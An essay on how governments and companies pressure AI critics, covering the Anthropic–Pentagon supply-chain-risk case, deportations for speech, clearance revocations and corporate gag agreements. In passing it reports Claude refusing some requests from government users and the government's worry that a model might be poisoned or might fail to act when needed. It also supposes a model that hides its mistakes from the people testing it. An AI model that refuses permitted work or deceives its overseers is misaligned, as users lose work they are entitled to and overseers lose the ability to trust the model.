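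That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

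Both sides also argued in public. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

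At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that nobody who does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal notices under both laws reached the company on 4 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

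### Ending a contract, barring a company and pressing others to drop it

These announcements mixed up three acts that have very different legal footing.

Nobody in the case disputed that the government may end a contract. When the California judge, Rita Lin, first blocked the measures on 26 March, she left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as saying that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude".

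A supply-chain-risk designation bars a company from an agency's future purchases, whether as a bidder or a subcontractor. A firm that writes software for the Pentagon cannot use Claude in that work, though it can still use Claude for other customers. Trump's order applied a similar bar to the whole government, which Hegseth had no authority to do under section 3252.

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" pressed third parties to drop Anthropic altogether. Taken literally, it would have required an aircraft manufacturer to stop using Claude in its payroll office. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed such a ban and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it, but he never withdrew it. Such a threat can work without legal force because the Pentagon can quietly decline to renew a contractor's contracts. Over 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about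 being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in defence.

### The government's argument and Anthropic's

The government argues first that commanders cannot rely on a tool when planning if its maker decides which missions it will support. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, a department that distrusts the developer cannot be sure what a new version will do.

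The rest of the argument is about who decides how the military uses technology. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the department said it could not let a private company dictate how it uses tools in a national security emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The government also denies that Anthropic's opinions had anything to do with the designation. It argues that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only after it refused a contract term they considered essential.

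Anthropic first argues that it asked for little. Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him saying the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". He had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic says it cannot access, change or switch off a model running on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before approving it. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei also told the Pentagon that his company had no objection to the operation in question.

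The rest of the case concerns punishment. A customer that no longer trusts a supplier can stop buying from it without calling it a danger to the country or frightening its other customers. Trump and Hegseth did both a day after Amodei's public refusal, in language that attacked the company's politics and rhetoric. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic its clearance with the same two limits in place. The company believes Congress wrote these laws against hostile outsiders who tamper in secret, which does not describe a firm that states its terms openly in a negotiation.

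The reliability argument is a good reason not to build a weapon around Claude, but it does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using the model.

### What the California judge treated as signs of pretext

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin granted a temporary injunction 17 days later. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her attack on the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. Her full ruling on 27 August relied heavily on the government's files. Officials had produced little more than a four-page memo by Michael to justify the section 3252 designation.

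The order of events looked suspicious because Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and Michael's memo is dated the following Monday. Before then, nothing in the files identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Michael was also the wrong person to write the assessment because he was negotiating the contract at the time. In December 2024, Congress had dropped the statute's requirement that the Pentagon's intelligence chief provide an assessment. But the department's procurement rule, *Determination and notification*, still contains that requirement, and Lin held officials to it.

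The government's reasons also changed. In his memo, and again in a court declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it has no technical means to do this, and the government did not rebut it. A week later Michael dropped the claim, and the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. The remaining reason was distrust of the company, which Michael had attributed in his memo partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

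Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. The email is more ambiguous than Lin made it sound, because an agreement would have solved the problem if it was only about Anthropic's refusal. But the government had told the court that it feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and an official with that fear would not have been trying to close a deal.

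Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not shown it would have done the same without the criticism, as the legal test for retaliation requires. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the label, since there was no evidence that the matter was urgent. She held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary subverting a system under the statute. She also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered a milder measure. He did not discuss any in the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees.

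Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the judges already said that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation.

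At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, she and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the motive is irrelevant under section 4713.

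The majority also thought the evidence was sufficient. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He noted that Claude had refused requests from government users, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

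Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The two courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not "an adversary" under section 3252 but is "any person" under section 4713. But the courts also disagreed about why officials acted. Lin concluded that they were punishing public criticism, while the majority concluded that they were responding to a refusal. The acts under review may partly explain this, since Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the most hostile language, while the petition in Washington concerned the formal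 designation.

Lin and Katsas also described the technology differently. Lin treated the two limits as contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce such terms through training. Both can be partly right, because a developer that cannot change a model already in use still decides how the next one will behave.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which every software company does to its own product. The statute also requires the manipulation to deny or disrupt some function, so not every design choice would count. But any safety limit denies someone a function, and AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests.

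The majority's ruling on notice is also hard to defend. It held that telling Anthropic promptly and letting it object afterwards was enough, and that a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In August the same court had ruled in *Hesai* that the government must warn a company before listing it as a "Chinese military company", unless there is a particular need for speed. The cases differ because Hegseth had invoked section 4713's exception for urgent cases. But he had also given his own department six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that Claude was not an immediate danger, even if the Pentagon wanted to avoid losing a working tool during a war.

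### Where the case stands

Despite the split result, contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, because the government needed to win under only one of the two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California court has granted a permanent injunction in the section 3252 case, and Lin's ruling also covers Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Before the courts intervened, Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

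On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers wrote in the petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

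In the latest known step, on 18 November, the government asked the full court to deny Anthropic a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is difficult to accept given the warning in the second National Law Review article, written for contractors, that officials could now use the law against any American supplier whose technical restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

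### What the case means for individual critics

An individual cannot receive this label merely for criticising AI. Both statutes let officials exclude suppliers, so they pose no risk to a campaigner or academic who sells nothing to the government. They could be used against a small firm that tests AI models for the Pentagon.

The reasoning in the two rulings could still affect other critics. Lin held that an argument about the military use of AI is protected speech even when it arises from a contract negotiation, and that officials cannot justify a punishment simply by mentioning national security. This would help a critic in a similar position, but a district court's ruling does not bind other judges. The D.C. Circuit's decision carries more weight and favours the government. Under its reasoning, officials can defeat a retaliation claim by identifying something the critic refused to do.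 An outside expert who declined to sign a secrecy agreement and also criticised the programme could face the same defence.

Individuals can sue under the Constitution too, but few could do what Anthropic did. It went to court five days after it received the notices, with large law firms and evidence of enormous losses. It had months of emails with the under secretary who wrote the memo against it. Fifteen outside briefs supported it in Washington, including one from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Above all, Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. An official who quietly drops a critic from an advisory panel leaves no such evidence. Even with these advantages, Anthropic had not returned to Pentagon work more than eight months later.

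The case may also make people more careful about what they say. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Although the government did not write the brief, a researcher who hopes to work on a federal project could reasonably worry that someone will use their warnings the same way.

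Anthropic is an unusual critic. It sells AI to the military and is accused in an unconfirmed report of building a system to monitor activists. If it wins its case, companies will be safer when they set conditions on the use of their products, but people who want those products off the market will gain much less.

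## Detention, visas and security clearances

Losing a visa may force a person to leave the country, and losing a security clearance may end a career, whereas a blacklisted company can usually find other customers. In 2025, American officials used immigration law against foreign students and campaigners, and President Trump cancelled the clearances of people who had criticised him. No AI safety critic is publicly known to have faced either measure because of their criticism. The closest case is Imran Ahmed, a British campaigner who has criticised chatbots, but his dispute with the government is about social media.

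### Deportation on foreign-policy grounds

American law lets the government deport a noncitizen if the Secretary of State reasonably believes that the person's presence or activities "would have potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". The person can be a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) and need not have committed a crime. The power makes sense for someone such as a fugitive foreign official whose presence is damaging relations with an ally.

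To protect speech, Congress normally bars the Secretary from acting because of a person's beliefs, statements or associations if they would be lawful in the United States. But the Secretary can override this limit by personally determining that the person's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign-policy interest.

In 1999 the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, ruled in the case of Mario Ruiz Massieu, a former Mexican prosecutor. It held that a single reasonable letter from the Secretary of State was enough evidence, and that the government did not have to prove the consequences the Secretary predicted. Both the board and the immigration judges belong to the Justice Department. Someone who loses before the board can ask a federal appeals court to review the removal order, but may have to wait in detention.

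Ruiz Massieu had earlier tried to go to an independent court. In 1996 federal judge Maryanne Trump Barry, Donald Trump's sister, agreed with him that the foreign-policy ground was unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed her ruling because he should have finished the immigration process first. Several people have lost for the same reason since 2025.

In principle, a Secretary of State could use this power against an AI critic. The Trump administration treats American leadership in AI as a foreign-policy goal, so a Secretary could write a letter saying that a Canadian researcher who campaigns for a halt to AI development is undermining that goal. No Secretary is known to have written such a letter.

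Revoking a visa requires even less. The State Department can do so at its discretion at any time, and courts can review the revocation only in narrow circumstances. The government can then try to deport the former visa holder for no longer having a valid visa.

### Rümeysa Öztürk's article

In March 2024 Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts, and three other students wrote a campus newspaper article criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. A year later the State Department revoked her visa, and masked immigration agents in plain clothes seized her on a street near her home. She spent 45 days in detention before a federal judge ordered her release. The article was the only basis the authorities gave for revoking her visa, according to Reuters' *Pro-Palestinian Tufts University graduate targeted by Trump administration returns to Turkey*.

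The Department of Homeland Security said publicly that Öztürk had "engaged in activities in support of Hamas". The Independent's *Case dropped against Tufts student who was grabbed off the street* reports that officials had already acknowledged in internal State Department documents that there was no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public statements in support of a terrorist organisation. Gainor (2026), in *Immigration judge terminates removal proceedings against Tufts student detained by Trump administration*, quotes a memo in which the department claimed that she might damage American foreign policy by making the campus hostile to Jewish students. A senior diplomat also repeatedly warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio that courts would probably reject the removal of visas and green cards for protected speech.

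The documents are unusually good evidence of a pretext. Most people who lose a visa never see the memo about it, and the public has these documents only because a judge unsealed them in a separate lawsuit.

On 29 January 2026, an immigration judge ended the deportation case against Öztürk because DHS had not proved that she was removable, according to a letter from her lawyers, *Ozturk v. Hyde, et al., Fed. R. App. P. 28(j) Letter* (ACLU, 2026). DHS called the decision "judicial activism" and appealed. In April the administration fired the judge. The Justice Department has dismissed many immigration judges since 2025, so this case may not have been the reason, but judges whose employer is also a party to their cases will almost certainly notice the firing.

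A week after the firing, Öztürk's lawyers announced a settlement. Vermont Public's *Rümeysa Öztürk settles with US government and returns to Turkey* (2026) reports that the government acknowledged she had been in the country lawfully throughout and promised to treat the cancellation of her student record as though it had never happened. Having finished her doctorate, she went home to Turkey, and DHS said it was glad she had "self-deported".

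### What judges have said about the policy

In *AAUP v. Rubio*, two academic associations challenged the policy behind arrests like Öztürk's. After a trial in Boston, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation because they supported Palestinians and criticised Israel. Associated Press' *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status in First Amendment* (2026) reports that government witnesses acknowledged the campaign had targeted more than 5,000 protesters. Other witnesses said fear had led some academics to stop their activism.

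The remedy Young issued in January 2026 is narrower than his criticism of the government. It protects noncitizens who belonged to one of the two associations between 25 March and 30 September 2025, if their immigration status has not expired and they have not committed a crime since. If the government changes such a person's status, the court will presume that the change was retribution. This presumption is valuable because retaliation is hard to prove, but it does not protect AI researchers who never joined either association.

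The case is now before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. *1st Circ. Asked To Stop Student Removals For Palestine Speech* (Eakin, 2026) reports that in August the academic groups asked for an injunction against the policy itself. The government filed a response on 29 October, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published as *Government's Response and Reply* (2026). No decision from the appeals court is known.

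In August 2026 a judge in California, Noël Wise, went further, ruling that deporting foreign students for protected speech was unconstitutional. Stanford University's student newspaper had sued over the same powers. Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, quotes Wise as writing that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take". The newspaper said that foreign students had turned down stories, asked it to take down their old articles, or quit. This is more direct evidence of a chilling effect than the Wikipedia and Facebook studies provide, though it comes from one side of a lawsuit.

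Wise also found that the government had targeted people for speech on other subjects, including criticism of Charlie Kirk after his killing. This finding matters most to AI critics because it shows that the practice extended beyond speech about Gaza. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech* reports that the government has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That court's rulings bind federal judges in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

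The Supreme Court has not settled how far the First Amendment protects noncitizens from deportation. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), it said that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech. But in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), it let the government deport permanent residents for having once belonged to the Communist Party. The government's argument that admission is a privilege therefore has some legal basis, though it applies much better to someone seeking a first visa than to someone who has lived in the United States for ten years.

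### Months before an independent judge

Someone already under arrest needs a quick ruling more than a good one. The traditional way to seek release is habeas corpus, in which a court orders officials to free a person they are holding unlawfully. Öztürk won her release this way. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that people in her position in New York, Connecticut and Vermont can no longer use it.

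In April 2025, agents arrested Mohsen Mahdawi at the end of his interview for American citizenship. Mahdawi, a green-card holder, grew up in the West Bank and studies at Columbia University. Rubio had determined that he was a threat to foreign policy, alleging among other things that he had called for Israel's destruction and intimidated bystanders at protests. A federal judge released him about two weeks later. But three Second Circuit judges held in *Mahdawi v. Trump* (2026) that the lower court had no power to order his release, because Congress has barred district judges from hearing legal questions "arising from any action taken or proceeding brought to remove an alien". Mahdawi could raise his free-speech claim only in an appeals court, after a final removal order.

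The three judges did not decide whether the government had punished Mahdawi for his opinions. They have a fair argument on the wording of the statute, which mentions habeas corpus by name and was meant to stop people from fighting the same deportation in two courts at once. Other judges on the court had read it differently in 2025, according to the opinions in the Second Circuit's *Ozturk v. Hyde; Mahdawi v. Trump*. The practical objection is the time that deportation proceedings take. An immigration judge ended Mahdawi's case in February 2026 because the government had not properly authenticated Rubio's determination. The Board of Immigration Appeals revived it, and the immigration judge then ordered his removal. Fifteen months after his arrest, no appeals court had ruled on his constitutional claim, and he would have spent that whole period in custody if he had not been released. Michael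 Tan, one of his lawyers, says in The Daily Record's *Appeals court overturns order releasing pro-Palestinian advocate Mahdawi* (2026) that the government now claims a power to detain people for months or years to censor them.

The government's lawyers also produced a 2015 police report in which a gun-shop owner claimed that Mahdawi had talked about building guns to kill Jews. That allegation is more serious than speech and, if true, would be a good reason to worry about him. Mahdawi denied it, and the FBI interviewed him and closed its inquiry in 2015. The government gave him permanent residence without conditions in 2018, and the allegation is not among the reasons the court quotes from Rubio's determination.

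A detainee normally has to file a habeas petition where he is held, so a quick transfer can determine which judges hear the case. On the day of Mahdawi's arrest, agents drove him to an airport to fly him to Louisiana but missed the flight.

The appeals courts disagree about whether people like Mahdawi can use this route. The Third Circuit in Philadelphia ruled against Mahmoud Khalil, another Columbia activist, in January 2026, and he has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The government has asked the same court to overturn a ruling in favour of Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, according to Reuters' *Anti-Israel activist Mahmoud Khalil asks US Supreme Court to hear immigration case*. Immigration proceedings continue in the meantime, and on 30 November an immigration judge cleared the way for Khan Suri's deportation, according to Deese (2026) in *Judge clears way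 for deportation of Georgetown scholar*.

### Visa bans on online-safety campaigners

A government has more freedom to keep people out than to remove them. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but the government refused him entry. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should not examine such a refusal further if officials give a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". Someone abroad who is denied a visa for political reasons therefore has almost no way to challenge the decision.

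In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. The other four ran campaign groups. One of them was Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches harmful online content. Rubio said the five had organised efforts to make American platforms "punish American viewpoints they oppose". The complaint has some basis in Breton's case, because European regulation can affect what Americans see. Ahmed, however, has no regulatory power. He publishes reports and asks companies and politicians to act on them, as most campaigners do.

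The decision mainly prevents four of the five from visiting the United States. Ahmed lives there as a permanent resident with an American wife and child, so it could lead to his detention and deportation. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him without a hearing, as Dawn's *Deportation of UK social media campaigner blocked* (2025) reports.

In September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the case. She said Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appellate ruling deprived her of jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She was probably referring to the Mahdawi decision, which binds federal judges in Manhattan. She left the earlier restraining order in place when she ruled.

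Ahmed can reasonably be counted as a critic of AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's website, which carries his response to the ruling, *We will not be silenced* (2026), lists AI among the organisation's main topics. In 2025 its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and found that ChatGPT often gave them harmful advice on subjects such as self-harm and drugs. But Rubio's stated reason for the ban concerned pressure on platforms to remove speech, and no public evidence connects the ban to the chatbot research. If the government deported Ahmed, it would probably be for something other than his criticism of AI.

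### Foreign staff at AI companies

AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many foreign staff begin on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled worker to a sponsoring employer. A worker who loses the job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

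Suppose an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model. If she objects, she risks losing her salary, as an American colleague would, and also her right to live in the country where her children go to school. The company doesn't have to mention her visa or contact the government, because she already knows that her visa depends on her job. This may be the most common way immigration law discourages AI safety criticism, and it would leave almost no record.

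In December 2025, according to press reports, the US State Department told consular staff to check whether H-1B applicants had worked in fields such as fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to seek a refusal for anyone responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. A hostile reading of that instruction could cover someone whose job is to stop a chatbot from giving out extremist propaganda. The stated purpose was to protect free speech, but the instruction gives staff at AI companies a reason to keep safety work off their CVs. No refusal of an AI safety researcher on this basis is publicly known.

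Green card holders do not depend on an employer to stay in the country, but only citizens are exempt from these powers. Khalil and Mahdawi had green cards when agents arrested them.

### The charges against Oppenheimer

A security clearance lets a person see classified information. Someone who tests whether an AI model could help build a nuclear weapon may need one to judge the model's answers. The agency that holds the information usually decides who gets a clearance. Its officials look at debts, drug use, foreign contacts and similar factors, and resolve doubts against the applicant. This is reasonable because they have to predict whether someone will keep a secret and can't wait for proof, but it also means they could treat an unwelcome opinion as a sign of bad character.

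The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 these advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and five colleagues wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". President Truman ordered the programme anyway.

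In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the commission sent him a letter of charges. Nearly all the charges concerned communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before 1943. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and kept discouraging other scientists from working on it after Truman's decision to develop it.

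The most damaging charge concerned an incident in early 1943 that was unrelated to the hydrogen bomb. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, told Oppenheimer about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he took months to report the approach and then lied to security officers about it. A security official could fairly hold that against him, but the commission had known about the episode when it cleared him in 1947. The main new complaint against him was that he had since given unwelcome advice.

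A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed on his conversations with his lawyers. Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about any future role.

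The commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one on 29 June. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, an opponent of Oppenheimer, wrote an opinion that relied on Oppenheimer's associations and "fundamental defects in his character". Strauss denied that Oppenheimer's advice on the bomb had influenced the ruling. Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant expired the next day. The commission could have kept him away from secrets by not consulting him, so the ruling added little security and mainly served to discredit him.

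Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm found that the commission had broken its own rules and vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She concluded that the case probably had less to do with protecting secrets than with discrediting him in the debate over nuclear policy. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

### Why courts rarely restore a clearance

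Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problems. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether the refusal was justified. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are badly placed to predict who will betray a secret.

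That makes sense for a case like Egan's. But lower courts have often applied the ruling to discrimination and retaliation claims, which concern an official's motive rather than the applicant's reliability. The justices left an opening by saying their rule held unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise".

Since 2014, federal law (50 U.S.C. 3341(j)) has prohibited officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is an employee's report of wrongdoing or danger to an approved recipient such as an inspector general. An employee can complain within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The statute does not let the employee ask a court to review the merits of the clearance decision, and it does not cover ordinary public criticism. An AI evaluator who told an inspector general about a dangerous model would have some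 protection, but one who made the same point on television, without revealing any secret, would have to rely on the First Amendment.

### The clearances Trump revoked in 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and 49 former intelligence officials. The officials had signed a 2020 letter saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. In March he ordered agencies to withdraw access to classified information from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and other opponents, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency and vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

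In his order against Krebs, Trump openly complained that Krebs had denied the election was stolen, so he was hardly relying on a pretext. He also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and Krebs left the company within days. An outspoken AI researcher whose colleagues need clearances could likewise become a liability to their employer.

Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop applying Trump's order to him, finding that he had probably suffered retaliation and had received none of the individual review that normally precedes a revocation. The judge left agencies free to revoke the clearance through the usual process for other reasons. The government appealed. Zaid's early success suggests that *Egan* gives more protection to an agency that follows the usual process, even perfunctorily, than to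 a president who skips it. That is somewhat reassuring, but officials may learn only to complete the formal steps when they retaliate.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of another 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence. They included Vinh Nguyen, a senior AI specialist at the National Security Agency who had earlier worked on intelligence about Russian cyber operations. He lost his clearance because of an old dispute about Russia, and there is no sign that his views on AI had anything to do with it.

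### Police warnings and travel limits in China

Chinese police can reprimand a critic without taking away a job or a visa. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven patients from a local market had SARS. He soon added that doctors were still identifying the virus. On 3 January police summoned him and had him sign a letter of admonition accusing him of making untrue statements that had "severely disturbed social order". In answer to a question on the form, he wrote that he could stop.

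The officers wanted to prevent panic. They decided the case themselves, and their evidence was a screenshot of a message that misnamed the virus but correctly warned of the danger. Li went back to work, caught Covid-19 and died on 7 February. In March a national inquiry found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family. Li had no practical way to contest the reprimand while his information was still useful. An expert who warns about a new technology is in a similar position, because the warning has to come before anyone can prove it.

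Chinese authorities have also restricted travel by people who work in AI. In early 2025, newspapers reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American police would detain them. Some staff at the AI company DeepSeek reportedly had to hand in their passports. Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving the country if it thinks their departure could endanger national security, and the government doesn't have to publish its reasons.

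The reported aim was to keep valuable knowledge in China, and none of the people named in these reports is known as a critic of AI. The travel limits could still harm safety research, since Chinese scientists who can't attend conferences abroad can't discuss dangerous models with researchers there. They also learn that the state is watching who talks to foreigners.

### Blocking the doors at OpenAI

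American police have arrested AI safety critics, but on ordinary charges. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in 2024 and 2025, expecting to be arrested. Prosecutors charged several of them with misdemeanours such as trespassing, which apply regardless of what a protest is about.

The defendants had protections that Öztürk and Krebs lacked. The law already defined their offences, and they could see the evidence, ask for a jury and summon witnesses. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a stage in San Francisco and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify at the defendants' trial.

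Ordinary charges can still punish opinion when the offence is trivial, and Lux Claridge's arrest for clapping is the clearest American example so far.

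## How AI companies and secrecy rules silence insiders and critics

Unlike an arrest at a public meeting, a contract can silence an employee without anyone outside the company noticing. Employees are often the only people who know how a new AI model behaved in testing, but a company can treat their warnings as leaks, and if the government has classified the work, the same warning can be a crime. The best-documented company cases all concern OpenAI, partly because former employees and journalists exposed its paperwork, so they are poor evidence of how it compares with its competitors.

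### How a warning becomes a leak

Suppose a tester finds that a new model hides its mistakes from the people checking it, and her managers decide to release it anyway. If she says publicly only that she is worried, few people will take much notice. To be believed, she has to name the model, describe the test and say who ignored the result. Nearly all of that is confidential, so the more detail she gives to support her warning, the easier it is for the company to call it a leak.

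The company has several ways to stop or punish her, most of which also have a respectable purpose:

- **A confidentiality agreement.** She almost certainly signed one when she was hired. Companies need these agreements to stop engineers from taking plans to a competitor, but the usual wording covers a failed safety test as well as a training method.
- **A non-disparagement agreement.** This bars her from criticising the company even if she relies entirely on public facts. It protects a reputation, not a secret.
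- **Equity.** AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units. If the company can cancel them or stop her from selling them, speaking out could cost her most of her savings.
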